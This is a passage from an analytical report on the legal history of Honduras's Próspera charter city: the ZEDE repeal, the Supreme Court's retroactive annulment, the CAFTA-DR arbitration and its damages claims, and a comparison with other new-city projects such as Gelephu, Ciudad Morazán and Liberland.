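These counts of residents, companies and dollars all come from the company or its founder, though journalists have reported independently on the backers and the deals. The investment figure rests on Brimen's testimony and unaudited accounts. Some of the numbers are also hard to reconcile. Brimen reports 483 "legal entity formations", up 140 per cent in a year, which implies about 200 in March 2025, yet the company told the arbitrators that it had more than 300 active entities that July. Either a hundred new ones appeared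 in four months or the two counts measure different things. The figure of 255 is the most believable, because the company would have liked it to be larger.

### The promises

Honduras made its promises in layers, so that a government that got past one would run into the next.

The outermost protection was the constitution. Congress could remove the ZEDE articles only by a two-thirds vote in two successive sessions. A government with enough deputies could do this in two months, as 2013 had shown, and the Supreme Court could remove them without Congress, as 2012 had shown.

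Repealing the organic law also required a two-thirds vote of Congress, plus a referendum if the zone had enough inhabitants. Even after repeal, the law would stay in force for existing residents and investors for the length of their contracts, and for at least ten years. Honduras had repealed three earlier special regimes, for tourism and farm exports, and each time it let companies already inside keep their rights. At least one was still using the farm-export regime almost 20 years after its repeal. But those regimes offered little more than relief from taxes and duties, which cost a government little to honour. A government that thought the ZEDEs violated national sovereignty would be unlikely to want another ten years of them.

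The most inventive protection came from a treaty with Kuwait, in which Honduras promised in January 2014 that the ZEDE rules would last at least 50 years for Kuwaiti investors. Próspera's investors were not Kuwaiti, but the organic law had a most-favoured-nation clause, which gave everyone in a ZEDE whatever Honduras granted others under its international trade agreements. CAFTA-DR, the free trade agreement between the United States, five Central American countries and the Dominican Republic, has a similar clause for American investors. CAMP confirmed in writing in 2017 that any investor in a ZEDE could rely on the 50-year promise.

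The two clauses are not equally strong. The one in the organic law is only as secure as that law. The one in CAFTA-DR does not depend on Honduran law, but arbitrators have disagreed for years about how far an investor can rely on protections in another country's treaty, and CAMP's opinion does not bind them.

In March 2021 Honduras Próspera added a legal stability agreement, a contract in which the state promised to keep the ZEDE rules in place for the company and for the zone's other investors and inhabitants. It runs until 15 January 2064, 50 years after the Kuwait treaty, or until ten years after the last change to the ZEDE law, whichever is later. If Honduras broke it, the company could claim a fixed sum, initially $45 million, instead of proving its losses. The agreement was amended on 18 November 2021, ten days before an election in which the leading opposition candidate was promising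 to abolish the zones. The amendment raised the sum to $150 million and added 10 per cent a year, which brings it to well over $200 million by the end of 2025.

The contract's weak point is that the Technical Secretary signed it for Honduras, and in a thinly populated zone like Próspera the developer nominates the Technical Secretary. In 2017, Brimen's fund warned CAMP that investors would probably not accept an agreement with the Technical Secretary alone as sufficient protection. The law gave the Technical Secretary the power to sign, but a Honduran politician who had never voted for the contract could fairly ask whether the state had really negotiated it.

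### How an investor sues a state

The last protection was investor–state arbitration. A foreign company harmed by a government would normally have to sue in that government's courts, but many treaties let it go to arbitrators instead. Honduras consented in advance in CAFTA-DR, and an American investor completes the agreement to arbitrate by filing a claim. The investor must be foreign, so it mattered that Brimen and Delgado had incorporated in Delaware.

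The investor first gives notice, waits in case the two sides can settle, and gives up the right to pursue the same claim for damages in local courts. Most cases then go to the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), a World Bank body that administers cases but does not decide them. Each side appoints one arbitrator, and the two sides normally agree on a third to preside. Outsiders can ask to submit arguments. In Próspera's case, ICSID lists such requests from the Free Cities Foundation, which promotes autonomous zones, and Infinita City, a biotechnology promoter with a subsidiary in Próspera.

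The arbitrators decide whether they have jurisdiction, whether the state broke the treaty or an investment agreement, and how much the investor lost. Under CAFTA-DR, the state must pay compensation if it expropriates an investment and must give investors "fair and equitable treatment", which tribunals often take to include respect for expectations that the state itself created. The company therefore emphasizes speeches and letters in which Honduran officials promised stability. A losing state cannot appeal to its own courts and can only ask a new ICSID panel to annul the award on narrow grounds, such as a serious breach of procedure. Other ICSID member states must treat the award as a final judgment of their own courts, although state immunity still protects embassies and much other government property from seizure.

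Under CAFTA-DR, a tribunal can order Honduras to pay money or return property, but Honduras may pay instead of returning the property, so arbitration cannot force it to keep a ZEDE. Arbitration does only part of what Romer wanted a foreign guarantor to do, because it makes breaking the promise expensive but puts no one in charge of keeping it. Honduras would owe the money to the developers, and someone who had moved to Roatán for the ZEDE's rules would get nothing unless they had also invested there and could sue under a treaty that covered them.

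In Próspera's *Legal Stability Disclosure and Disclaimer* (2024), the developer and its affiliates maintain that the law protects existing zones until at least January 2064. They also warn residents that anyone who relies on that position accepts "all risks of loss" and can hold only Honduras responsible.

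## What happened when Honduras turned against Próspera?

Honduras broke with Próspera five months after making the last of its promises to the zone. Xiomara Castro, who had campaigned on abolishing the ZEDEs, won the presidential election in November 2021 and took office in January 2022. Since then, Congress has repealed the ZEDE law, the Supreme Court has ruled that the zones never had a valid legal basis, and the developer has gone to arbitration. Próspera still operates under the ZEDE law, which its administration considers binding despite the court's ruling.

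### The repeal

Many Hondurans associated the zones with the previous president, Juan Orlando Hernández, whom Honduras extradited to the United States on drug-trafficking charges in the same week as the repeal. In February 2022 Castro appointed a commissioner, Fernando García, to lead the campaign against the ZEDEs. He addressed Congress on 20 April, and the deputies voted on two decrees that night.

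In Honduras Próspera Inc.'s contemptuous account of the session, deputies sang the national anthem with raised fists, heard from nobody who worked in a zone, and passed both decrees unamended by a show of hands, one at 10:54 pm and the other just after midnight. The tribunal in the company's case gives a drier account in ICSID's *Decision on Preliminary Objections Under Article 10.20.5 of CAFTA-DR* (2025), but agrees with the company on what the decrees did.

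Decree 33 repealed the organic law immediately. Decree 32 would have removed the ZEDE articles from the constitution, but it needed a second two-thirds vote in the next yearly session, and Congress never held that vote. In September 2023, eight weeks before that session ended, the speaker, Luis Redondo, said the delay was a strategic response to "actions abroad", meaning the arbitration. The company thinks Castro's allies lacked the votes. This seems likelier, since her party, Libre, held well under half of the seats, though Redondo may also have worried about giving the arbitrators more evidence.

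The two-session rule therefore worked as the founders had hoped, and Honduras later conceded that Decree 32 never took effect. As a result, from April 2022 the constitution still allowed ZEDEs, but no law described how they should work. Neither decree mentioned the organic law's provision that it would stay in force for at least ten years after repeal, and their preambles only ruled out compensation.

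Officials disagreed about what the repeal meant. On 22 April Redondo called the investors criminals and said their zones had ceased to exist. The next day, the minister of the presidency announced a working group to find the investors a new legal framework. Also that day, the tax authority published a note accepting that the three existing ZEDEs (Próspera, Ciudad Morazán and Orquídea) were still in force and could last 50 years because of the promise to Kuwait. The note is good evidence for the company's position, since a government office reached the same conclusion unprompted, but a tax office cannot bind Congress or the courts.

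Some customs, tax and registry officials stopped dealing with the zone's companies, according to the developer, and outside investors became wary. Invercorp, an investment firm that had planned to fund mortgages for Próspera's apartments, pulled out in April 2023 because it could not measure the political risk. The intended main tenant of a port on the mainland also withdrew, and the developer shelved the port and three property projects. Yet the developer also tells the arbitrators that it raised $148.8 million in a funding round that continued after the repeal, as evidence that it could easily have financed its plans. Its backers may have been willing to bet on a legal fight when ordinary tenants and lenders were not.

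### The Supreme Court's ruling

The case that ended the regime began in July 2021, before Castro was elected, when the rector of the National Autonomous University of Honduras challenged the ZEDE law. Congress chose a new Supreme Court in February 2023, and a year later most of the judges in its Constitutional Chamber found the whole regime unconstitutional. Because they were not unanimous, the case went to the full court, which reached the same conclusion on 20 September 2024. It announced the result that day but published the judgment only on 25 November.

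The justices held, on grounds similar to those of the 2012 ruling against the REDs, that Congress had never had the power to create the ZEDEs. They called the ZEDE system illegitimate because it came from acts that "supplanted the sovereign will" of the assembly that wrote the constitution. They also adopted the arguments in the preamble to Decree 33.

The court ruled *ex tunc*, meaning that the regime was void from the start. Courts more often annul a law *ex nunc*, from the date of the judgment, so that what people did under it before then stands. The justices acknowledged that no Honduran court had made such a ruling retroactive before. They held that the investments and property of companies that had acted in good faith remained protected, but under ordinary Honduran law.

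The court's retroactive ruling did more damage to Próspera than the repeal had done, because promises made under a valid law can survive its repeal. Those promises included the ten-year survival clause and the clause that extended Kuwait's terms to everyone in a ZEDE. The same law gave the Technical Secretary the power to sign the stability agreement. If the law was never valid, those clauses and that power are void too. The court also purported to remove from national law even international provisions meant to create such zones, but a national court cannot release its country from treaty obligations to other countries.

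Próspera makes four main objections to the judgment:

- **Scope.** The rector's case, as the company describes it, challenged a single article on education policy, in a law that Congress had already repealed. The court widened it to the whole regime on its own initiative and disowned its 2014 rulings.
- **Retroactivity.** Honduras's law on constitutional cases protects legal situations that are already settled, and Honduran law has recognised acquired rights since the Civil Code of 1906.
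- **Coherence.** The court protected companies that "intended to become ZEDEs", but no company could become one, since a ZEDE is a political subdivision of Honduras. And offering ordinary law to people who had invested to get different law is no protection at all.
- **Fair hearing.** Investors lost their rights in a case to which they were not parties.

The company also criticizes the judges. The board that drew up the list of candidates excluded justices who had upheld the ZEDEs. The presiding justice, Rebeca Obando, is the aunt of Castro's son-in-law. She called the decisive session at three days' notice, when, according to press reports, nine sitting justices were unavailable. The court had given itself the power to use substitutes that the constitution doesn't mention.

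The objections to retroactivity and to the lack of a hearing are the strongest, because they hold even if the court was right about the constitution. The court could have closed the regime to newcomers and let existing investors keep their terms for ten years. The accusation that the court was packed is weaker than the company claims. Libre got only six of the 15 seats, while the National Party, which had created the ZEDEs, got five and the Liberal Party four. Judges who owed Castro nothing had already struck down similar zones, the REDs, in 2012. The 2014 rulings on which the company relies came from a chamber formed after Congress had dismissed four of those judges. Politicians had changed the court's membership both before it upheld such zones in three cases in 2014 and before it rejected them again in 2024.

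The government still did not close Próspera. In October 2024 police and municipal officials chained and locked the gates of one of its buildings, and the mayor of Roatán demanded local taxes and permit fees. The company calls this intimidation. From the municipality's point of view, it followed from the ruling, which had put everyone back under ordinary law. Jorge Colindres, who had succeeded Tristan Monterroso as Technical Secretary, declared the ruling void and carried on.

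Property owners have a more lasting problem. Land that joined the zone left the national property register, and nobody has set out how to return it. Until someone does, ownership of an apartment in Próspera depends on a register whose legal basis the Supreme Court has annulled.

### The arbitration

The company asked Honduras for talks in June 2022 and gave formal notice of a claim in September. Honduras appears to have answered neither letter. In December the developer, its land company and its arbitration center filed a claim with ICSID. The claimants appointed an American arbitrator, David Rivkin. ICSID's secretary-general appointed the other two arbitrators, Raúl Vinuesa and the tribunal's president, Juan Fernández-Armesto, in January 2024. Honduras then tried to disqualify a member of the tribunal, which delayed the case by almost six months.

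Honduras also withdrew from the ICSID Convention, effective 25 August 2024. This made new claims harder to bring but did not end existing cases.

Five days later Honduras raised its first objection, that the company should have gone to Honduran courts before going to arbitrators. It relied on its 1988 decree approving the ICSID Convention. The decree printed the whole treaty, but Honduras had inserted a paragraph of its own, between the last article and the signatures, requiring investors to use up every remedy in Honduras first. The Convention allows a state to set such a condition, but Honduras does not seem to have notified ICSID of it, and there is no sign that it raised the point in any of its four earlier ICSID cases.

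ICSID sent the tribunal's decision to the parties on 26 February 2025. The tribunal agreed with Honduras that the condition was valid despite its unusual location, but rejected the country's objection.

The tribunal held that CAFTA-DR, the later treaty, had displaced the 1988 condition, partly because the two conflicted. CAFTA-DR makes investors give up local proceedings over the same measures before they go to arbitration, so Honduras could not also require them to finish a court case first.

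The other reason was that suing in Honduras would have been futile. Honduras's lawyers said the company could have asked the Supreme Court to annul the two decrees. But by the time the tribunal decided, that court had endorsed Decree 33 and declared the entire regime void, in a judgment nobody could appeal. That judgment, the most harmful to Próspera in Honduras, therefore helped the company in the arbitration.

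The tribunal postponed the harder question of whether the stability agreement binds Honduras. Honduras denies that it does, which matters because the developer had nominated the official who signed the agreement for the state.

In October 2025 the company and its two co-claimants filed their main written argument. They contend that Honduras treated them unfairly by encouraging them to invest with a 50-year promise and then breaking it. They also claim they are entitled to the terms Honduras promised Kuwaiti investors, and allege breaches of the stability agreement and the zone's charter. They allege expropriation only "if" Honduras maintains that their rights no longer exist, because Honduras has formally decided little about the zone and has never shut it.

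Honduras has raised further objections, including one based on a CAFTA-DR clause that lets a state take measures "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. That wording leaves much of the judgement to the state, though it is disputed whether arbitrators may second-guess that judgement. Honduras can argue that a private government with its own police touches the core of its sovereignty, although a golf resort and a few office buildings are not an obvious threat. In March 2026 the tribunal refused to hear the objections separately, so the two sides will argue about jurisdiction, the merits and damages together. The company avoids another preliminary round, but it could still go through the whole case and lose on jurisdiction.

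Sarmiento (2026) reports in *Honduras se libra de pagar $460 millones a JLL Capital* that another ICSID tribunal decided in October that it had no jurisdiction over a Mexican company's $460 million claim.

### How $10.6 billion became $1.63 billion

News reports usually describe the case as a claim for nearly $11 billion, about what the company demanded when it filed in 2022. El Mostrador still put $10.7 billion in a headline in June 2026, and IISD's *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims* gives $10.8 billion. In their October 2025 argument, the claimants ask for $1.63 billion in compensation, plus $1 million for reputational harm, and interest after the award. Their first request is for Honduras to restore their rights, with money as the alternative.

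The claimants' argument includes a similar figure, $10.6 billion, as the value of the company's own business plan. Berkeley Research Group, a consultancy the claimants hired, valued the plan in four scenarios at $1.4 billion, $4.7 billion, $9.9 billion and $26.4 billion, and took the simple average. The most optimistic scenario, in which more than 1.6 million people live in Próspera by 2049, accounts for over 60 per cent of that average. The claimants use the average mainly to make their actual claim look modest.

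To calculate that claim, the experts compared what the business would have been worth if Honduras had kept its promises with what it is worth now. The first phase on Roatán, a town of 60,000 people, would have been worth $1.1 billion if it succeeded. An industrial park and port at La Ceiba, on the mainland, would have added $297 million, and a later expansion on Roatán $1.3 billion, for $2.7 billion in all. If the project had failed for reasons unrelated to Honduras's conduct, the company could still have sold its property for $354 million.

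The experts then estimated the odds of success from the five-year survival rates of American companies, excluding those that closed voluntarily. They used 71 per cent for firms that manage other companies, the nearest match they could find to a company that sells government services, and 68.6 per cent for real estate firms. They took the average, 69.8 per cent, as the chance of success for the first phase and La Ceiba each. The expansion would go ahead only if the first phase worked, so they multiplied 69.8 per cent by itself to get its chance of success, 48.7 per cent.

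Weighing success against failure in this way gave an expected value of $1.69 billion. The totals show what overall probability this implies. If *p* is the chance that the whole project succeeds, then

2.7*p* + 0.354(1 − *p*) = 1.69

and *p* is about 0.57. The experts' estimate therefore amounts to a 57 per cent chance that Próspera would have become roughly the city its founders planned.

Finally, they subtracted the value of what the company still has, $63.7 million, from $1.69 billion, which left $1.63 billion. The $63.7 million is the price its property would sell for without the ZEDE regime, about $65.4 million, minus the $1.7 million in cash it had lost since the repeal.

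The weakest step is the probability, because the experts treat survival as if it meant reaching the planned size. A company that survives five years may still be a small firm with one office, or in this case a golf resort with some apartments. The first phase is planned for 60,000 residents, but Próspera had 255 physical residents in March 2026. The repeal surely kept some people away, but even with a generous allowance for that, Próspera is far below its planned size.

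Other choices also raise the figure. The experts checked the plan's growth assumptions against Shenzhen, Singapore, Hong Kong, Dubai's financial district and two privately managed Chinese developments. They chose these places for their similar powers and industries, but most are famous successes. Frick and colleagues found that zones in developing countries typically grew no faster than the country around them. The experts also halved the usual allowance for the risk of investing in Honduras, reasoning that a ZEDE's own institutions would insulate it from the country. It is fair to exclude the risk that Honduras would break its promises, since a state should not pay less because it was likely to break them. But a town on Roatán would still have depended on Honduras's economy, airports and reputation.

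The $354 million failure value is also puzzling, because it comes from an appraisal in February 2024, almost two years after the repeal, yet is more than five times what the experts think the property would sell for without the regime. If buyers would have paid that much in 2024, the repeal had done little harm to land prices, but if the appraiser ignored the repeal, the figure reflects a market that no longer existed.

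The claimants' best reply is that tribunals have awarded large sums for projects that never opened. They cite a 2019 award of about $4.1 billion against Pakistan over a mine, in which the arbitrators relied on a detailed feasibility study. But it is much harder to know how many people would have moved to Próspera than to measure an ore deposit and look up the price of copper.

If the tribunal finds for the claimants but doubts their forecast, it has several smaller figures to choose from.

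| Measure | Amount | Position in the case |
|---|---|---|
| Average value of the business plan | $10.6 billion | Background only |
| Expected value minus what remains | $1.63 billion | The main claim for money |
| The same sum with no chance of success | $291 million | Follows from the experts' own figures |
| Fixed payment in the stability agreement | Over $200 million by the end of 2025 | Depends on whether the agreement binds Honduras |
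| Money invested so far | $166.3 million | The least the claimants say they should recover |

If the claimants win, an award in the low hundreds of millions seems more likely than $1.63 billion, because arbitrators often prefer to refund an investor's costs when a business has little history of profit. Even $1.63 billion is about 4 per cent of Honduras's annual output, which would be very painful but far from ruinous, unlike $10.7 billion.

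### A friendlier president

Castro's party lost the 2025 election, in which the ZEDEs were again a central issue, according to Tercera Información. Nasry Asfura of the National Party became president in January 2026, and relations with foreign investors improved quickly.

On 6 March Asfura signed the ICSID Convention again. His government presented this as a way to restore legal security and attract investment in infrastructure and energy. Indigenous, human rights and other civil society groups objected that the system favours foreign capital over collective rights and national sovereignty. The foreign ministry announced the ratification on 17 July, according to ABC Color's *Honduras formaliza su regreso a organismo de arbitraje de inversiones* (2026). El Heraldo's *Honduras regresa al Ciadi el 16 de agosto* (2026) reports that membership resumed on 16 August, after almost two years outside.

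The return made little difference to Próspera's case, which predated the withdrawal. It also did not revive the zones, which the investor guide *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026* (Cruz, 2026) describes as still legally void.

Asfura's government also signed an agreement with Próspera on 17 July. Radio Progreso (2026), a Honduran broadcaster critical of the project, asked in the editorial *Próspera: ¿prosperidad para quién?* why the president was giving legitimacy to a zone that the Supreme Court had found unconstitutional. A president can settle a lawsuit or decide not to enforce a judgment, but he cannot make a void law valid by signing an agreement. If the court's reasoning stands, Congress could not make it valid either, even with two-thirds votes in two sessions.

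The president's goodwill did not prevent legal conflict over Próspera. Próspera appointed a prosecutor, using a power that the organic law had given to ZEDEs but that, in the Supreme Court's view, had never existed. In September the attorney general's office filed a criminal complaint for treason and usurping public functions. El Heraldo's *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR* (2026) reports that the complaint names two people linked to Próspera. Congress, not the president, chooses the attorney general, whose office also defends Honduras in the arbitration. Próspera responded by proposing talks with the government and asked that the attorney general's office take part.

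A complaint is only a request for prosecutors to act, and they don't act on many of them. Libre politicians made similar accusations of treason in 2024 against deputies who had voted for the ZEDEs, and those cases appear not to have advanced. Still, a treason conviction carries up to 20 years in prison, and a Honduran would also lose their citizenship. The danger is greatest for the Hondurans who run the zone day to day, since its American investors can leave. The company says Monterroso, the first Technical Secretary, resigned after an assassination attempt.

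Opposition has continued. In October Tercera Información described popular movements mobilising against what it called a renewed offensive to privatise parts of the country, and Radio Progreso published its editorial on 27 November. A future government that wanted to close Próspera could therefore draw on plenty of public support and on a Supreme Court judgment that Asfura cannot repeal.

### What the treaty protects

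The promises in Honduran law failed one after another. Congress ignored the survival clause, and the court annulled the law that contained it. The two-session rule constrained Congress but not the court. The stability agreement may still be worth money, though Honduras disputes this. CAFTA-DR is the only protection still working as the founders intended, and it offers them only a claim for compensation.

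The claim may nevertheless have helped to keep Próspera open. If the government evicted the company, it would strengthen the company's case that it had been expropriated and might owe more. If it denounced the zone but left it running, it could argue that it had taken nothing. Redondo's remark about "actions abroad" suggests that Libre's leaders had considered this. If so, the treaty gave Honduras a reason to leave Próspera in its current state, where companies can still operate but few banks or large tenants will commit. That is better than closure, but much worse than the 50 years of settled rules the founders wanted.

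The treaty also ties Próspera to the United States. The company can sue only as an American investor, and lawyers from the US State Department attended the hearing on Honduras's first objection, as the treaty allows. Anyone who moves to Roatán to get away from the United States as an AI power would be relying on an agreement with the American government for the one guarantee that has held.

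## What became of the other new cities on land?

Próspera had legal powers that Honduras could take away. Most other new cities never gained such powers, and few people live in them. *Ciudad Morazán*, a Charter Cities Institute case study of a smaller Honduran zone with about 140 residents, called it probably the most successful charter city project in the world, judged by how many people lived on site.

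Eight projects cover most of the range of outcomes, from a plan in Madagascar that never became public to a city the king of Bhutan is building.

| Project | Legal basis | Who can end it | Residents | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romer's plan for Madagascar | None, only private talks with the president | The president or his successor | None | Ended with the coup of March 2009 |
| Ciudad Morazán, Honduras | The ZEDE law, since repealed and annulled | Congress, the Supreme Court, the government | About 140 in 2024 | Open, but mostly as rented housing |
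| Gelephu Mindfulness City, Bhutan | Royal charter of 2024 | Presumably the king and parliament | About 10,000, in a town that was already there | Under construction |
| Liberland, on the Danube | None, it claims land that no state wants | In practice, Croatia's police | No settled population | No state belonging to the United Nations recognises it |
| Network School, Malaysia | Ordinary Malaysian law | Malaysia, or the landlord | A few hundred in 2025 | A residential community with no powers of its own |
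| Praxis | None | Nobody, as there is nothing to revoke | None | An online community without a city |
| US "freedom cities" | None, Congress would have to pass a law | Congress | None | A proposal |
| Ciudad Blanca Tech Park, Honduras | None announced | Honduras, and the communities that own the land | None | Stalled after indigenous residents objected |

### Why most of them stalled

The most common obstacle is that no state has given the project any powers. This is true of the last five projects in the table, some of which had plenty of money or political support.

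The clearest case is Praxis, which the American entrepreneur Dryden Brown co-founded in 2019 to gather members online and then build them a city. In October 2024 it announced $525 million in financing, which it could draw on as it reached certain milestones. Brown also said he had gone to Greenland to try to buy it. A company can buy land almost anywhere, but only a government can exempt that land from its laws, and none has done so for Praxis.

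The Network School has residents. Srinivasan opened it in September 2024 in Forest City, a largely empty development that a Chinese company built on reclaimed land in Malaysia, close to Singapore. Members pay for a room, meals, a gym and classes, and live among people who share their interests. This follows the order in Srinivasan's book, where the community comes first and the territory later. For now, members have about the same rights as long-stay hotel guests. Malaysia decides who gets a visa, and its police and courts have the same authority there as anywhere else in the country.

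In March 2023, while campaigning for president, Donald Trump proposed a contest for charters to build up to ten new "freedom cities" on federal land. After he took office in 2025, a lobbying group that included people from Próspera pressed for a law that would let such cities avoid some federal regulation. The cities might suit an American biotechnology company that finds the regulators too slow, but they would still be inside the United States, so they wouldn't suit someone who wants to get away from a dominant AI power.

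Two other projects are based on national laws. Itana, a planned technology district near Lagos, works inside one of Nigeria's existing free zones, so it has the powers of an ordinary special economic zone. In 2025 Saint Kitts and Nevis, a Caribbean federation of two islands, passed a law that allows special zones. Olivier Janssens, an early investor in Bitcoin, hopes to use it to build a settlement called Destiny on Nevis.

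A change of government is the second most common cause, and it is more worrying because it affects projects that had already found a willing host. Madagascar's president lost power while Romer was still talking to him, and Ciudad Morazán lost its industrial tenants after the election that also turned Honduras against Próspera. Founders have put most of their effort into winning over the government in power, though the problem has usually been the one that followed.

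### Gelephu, a king's project

King Jigme Khesar Namgyel Wangchuck announced Gelephu Mindfulness City in December 2023 and established it by royal charter the following year. It is a special administrative region in southern Bhutan, on the border with India. Chandra (2026), in *Gelephu*, gives its area as 2,600 square kilometres, about 7 per cent of the country and more than three times the size of Singapore. The king hopes it will create jobs that persuade young people to stay, since many skilled Bhutanese have left.

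Prime Minister Tshering Tobgay told the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026 that the city would have autonomy in governance, legislation and the judiciary. He called it an "institutional blank slate" and named Singapore and Abu Dhabi as places to learn from. These promised powers are close to what a ZEDE had, and far broader than those Beijing gave Shenzhen.

Bhutan News Network's *From UN Sales Pitch to Reality* (2026), a critical article on the speech, asks which courts will hear disputes over land and how the city's legal system will fit with Bhutan's own. These basic questions are still open more than two years after the charter. The article also objects to the phrase "blank slate", because families already farm and run businesses in the area. Some former residents of Nepali origin say land there once belonged to their families. Bhutan drove out many thousands of Nepali-speaking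 people around 1990, and most have never been able to return, so these claims are unlikely to disappear.

The project has plenty of support in Bhutan. On 1 November 2026 about 40,000 volunteers built 108 stupas, Buddhist monuments 15 metres tall, along the river at Gelephu. They finished in about twelve hours, according to ABC News' *Thousands of volunteers build 108 stupas in a day* (2026), and some 200,000 people came to watch, in a country of fewer than 800,000.

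Foreign investors have been slower to commit. The Grenada Chronicle's *Tens of thousands build 108 Buddhist stupas for Bhutan ‘mindfulness’ city* (2026) reports that analysts doubt Bhutan can attract enough money, although Indian billionaire Gautam Adani joined as a founding member in January and an international airport is due to open in 2029. Some of the other partners are small. Bhutan News Network's *GMC collaborates with Canadian tech corp* (2026) describes a letter of intent for a data centre with a company that was losing money and had never run anything even a quarter as large. The population of 10,000 doesn't show that the city is succeeding, because those people lived in Gelephu before it had a charter.

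Gelephu's main advantage over Honduras is that the king who made the promise does not have to win elections. Bhutan's constitution requires him to step down at 65, in 2045. Until then Gelephu has a more dependable sponsor than any other project in the table. But it depends so heavily on his backing that it could suffer badly if he changed his mind or his successor had other priorities.

Gelephu also depends on India. Chandra writes that India strongly supports the city, partly to counter Chinese influence, and that the Indian ambassador and the head of India's military training team in Bhutan joined the king when he inspected the works in August 2026. China disputes part of Bhutan's border, and the two countries have no formal diplomatic relations. Someone who moved to Gelephu would be outside both AI poles, which is rare for a government-backed project, but would rely on India to keep China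 at a distance.

### Ciudad Morazán, a private developer's town

Ciudad Morazán is a ZEDE like Próspera. It falls under the same law and the same committee, CAMP, which approved it at the end of 2019. Its founder, Massimo Mazzone, is an Italian who runs a pharmaceutical business in Honduras. He first thought of building a district inside Próspera, then found that starting his own zone was easy enough. He copied many of Próspera's regulations word for word.

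The two places were for very different people. Mazzone built his for people earning $350 to $400 a month, on 24 hectares outside Choloma, Honduras's third largest city and a centre of factory work. A two-bedroom house of 60 square metres rented for $120. The first phase had 64 homes and four warehouses, inside a wall that the ZEDE law required because the zone had its own customs rules. During the negotiations Mazzone kept lowering the income tax he proposed to charge residents, until officials told him it could not go below 5 per cent.

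Mazzone took the design from Spencer Heath, an American inventor and lawyer, and his grandson, the anthropologist Spencer MacCallum. They argued that a single landlord could replace a local government. One company owns all the land, leases it out and uses the rent to pay for streets, security and other services. Better services let it charge more rent, so it has a reason to provide them. Residents don't vote, because the company is the only owner.

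In Hirschman's terms, residents have exit without voice. A lease usually lasts three months, so a dissatisfied tenant can leave quickly, and the company can decline to renew the lease of a tenant it dislikes. Mazzone says he had never had to, because bad neighbours left on their own. In a town of 140 people, staff can know everyone and deal with complaints in person. They settled a dispute about dog mess by building a dog park. It is hard to tell from this whether the arrangement would work for the planned population of 10,000, because staff would find it much harder to know residents personally and residents would have no council to appeal to.

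Residents came mostly for safety. Ursula Frederick had run a clothing shop in Choloma, where she paid gangs a "war tax" until they began taking her stock. She found Morazán on Facebook, moved there in May 2023 and became its "mayor", a community manager whom the company appoints, the following March. Alex Ugorji, who called Morazán "a libertarian city without any libertarians", was one of only two foreign residents, a married couple who had come because they believed in the project.

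Mazzone stopped investing after Xiomara Castro's party won the election of November 2021, because he feared expropriation. The large companies that had planned to move in all cancelled or paused their plans, according to the developer's own website, Ciudad Morazán. Mazzone later started building again, but switched from industry to housing. In posts on the same site, Ciudad Morazán (2025), Ugorji explains that families do not need customs exemptions and could move out in a day if the government seized the land, which a factory owner with heavy machinery could not do.

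This was a sensible response, but it removed much of the reason for having a special zone. An ordinary Honduran landlord already has most of the powers needed to run a walled estate with private guards and low rents, which may be why the town survived. Mazzone told the institute that it would probably have had several thousand residents if he had not stopped in 2021. Nobody can check this, and housing that many people would have required many times the 64 homes of the first phase.

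The Charter Cities Institute expects that Morazán would also benefit if Próspera won its arbitration. That seems optimistic, since an award would bring Próspera's owners money but would not revive the ZEDE law. Mazzone had not filed a claim when Foreign Policy in Focus' *Crypto Bros Are Trying to Bankrupt Honduras for Scuttling Their Private Cities* described the dispute. In March 2024 he had warned the government, "Let us work, or shut us down and face international consequences," but it did neither. CAFTA-DR would not cover him because he is Italian, but it might cover a company he owns in a member country.

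The institute praises the town but is more pessimistic about the model. Countries with weak institutions have the most to gain from such a zone and are the most willing to permit one, but they are also the most likely to turn against it after an election. The institute hopes to find governments that struggle to provide good services but are stable enough to keep their word. Its pessimism is more credible because it advised Morazán on its regulations and so had reason to be kind about the town.

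### Liberland, a claim without a host

Vít Jedlička, a Czech libertarian politician, tried to do without a host state. In April 2015 he proclaimed the Free Republic of Liberland on Gornja Siga, about seven square kilometres of wooded flood plain on the west bank of the Danube, between Croatia and Serbia. He argued that the land was *terra nullius*, meaning territory that belongs to no state.

The argument has some basis, because neither neighbour claims Gornja Siga. The Danube used to wind more than it does now, and the two countries disagree about whether their border follows the old land registers or the present river. If it follows the registers, as Croatia argues, Croatia would gain a good deal of land on the east bank and Gornja Siga would be Serbian. If it follows the river, as Serbia argues, Serbia would keep the east bank and Gornja Siga would be Croatian. If either country claimed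 Gornja Siga, a small area on the west bank, it would be accepting the other's position and giving up the larger area on the east bank.

So each government says that the land belongs to the other, not that it belongs to nobody. Serbia's foreign ministry called the proclamation frivolous and said it did not affect Serbia's border, which in its view runs along the Danube. Any settlement of the dispute would give Gornja Siga to one of the two countries and end Liberland's legal argument.

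Croatia polices the area even though the border dispute is unsettled. Its officers blocked access by land, arrested Jedlička within weeks of the proclamation and stopped boats on the river. In September 2023 they cleared away the shelters that a few settlers had put up. Hundreds of thousands of people have applied online for citizenship, but few of them could safely spend a night there. In 2024 Liberland's citizens elected Justin Sun, founder of the cryptocurrency network Tron, as prime minister.

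Gornja Siga is a rare exception to the Seasteading Institute's point that existing governments claim all land, but that has not helped Jedlička. Croatia and Serbia disagree about their border, but both object to a new country between them, and Croatia has police a short drive away. Even with a perfect legal argument, Jedlička would have needed either Croatia's tolerance or some way to stop its police.

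### Ciudad Blanca and the people already there

A government's permission is not enough to build a city when other people own or use the land. In July 2026 an American company, New Land LLC, was promoting Ciudad Blanca Tech Park, a "smart city" for La Mosquitia, the remote Caribbean lowland in eastern Honduras. Its videos showed skyscrapers, and its website offered investors benefits, as well as residence tied to how much they invested. The site would be at Brus Laguna, in a region that contains the Río Plátano Biosphere Reserve, a World Heritage Site. Miskito, Pech and Tawahka communities hold collective titles to much of the region's land, and by one count Honduras has titled more than a million hectares there.

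Política Argentina's *Ciudad "autónoma" en Honduras* (2026), which summarises an investigation by the Honduran outlet Contra Corriente, reports that residents and leaders in Brus Laguna said nobody had formally consulted them. Rolando Eude, president of the indigenous council Diunat, defended the project as an attempt to develop the region and denied that it was a ZEDE. Others replied that the talks had gone ahead without the rest of the population being properly informed. Illegal mining and land invasions already affect the territory, and residents wanted the consultation that their land titles require. After the criticism spread, part of the project's website disappeared.

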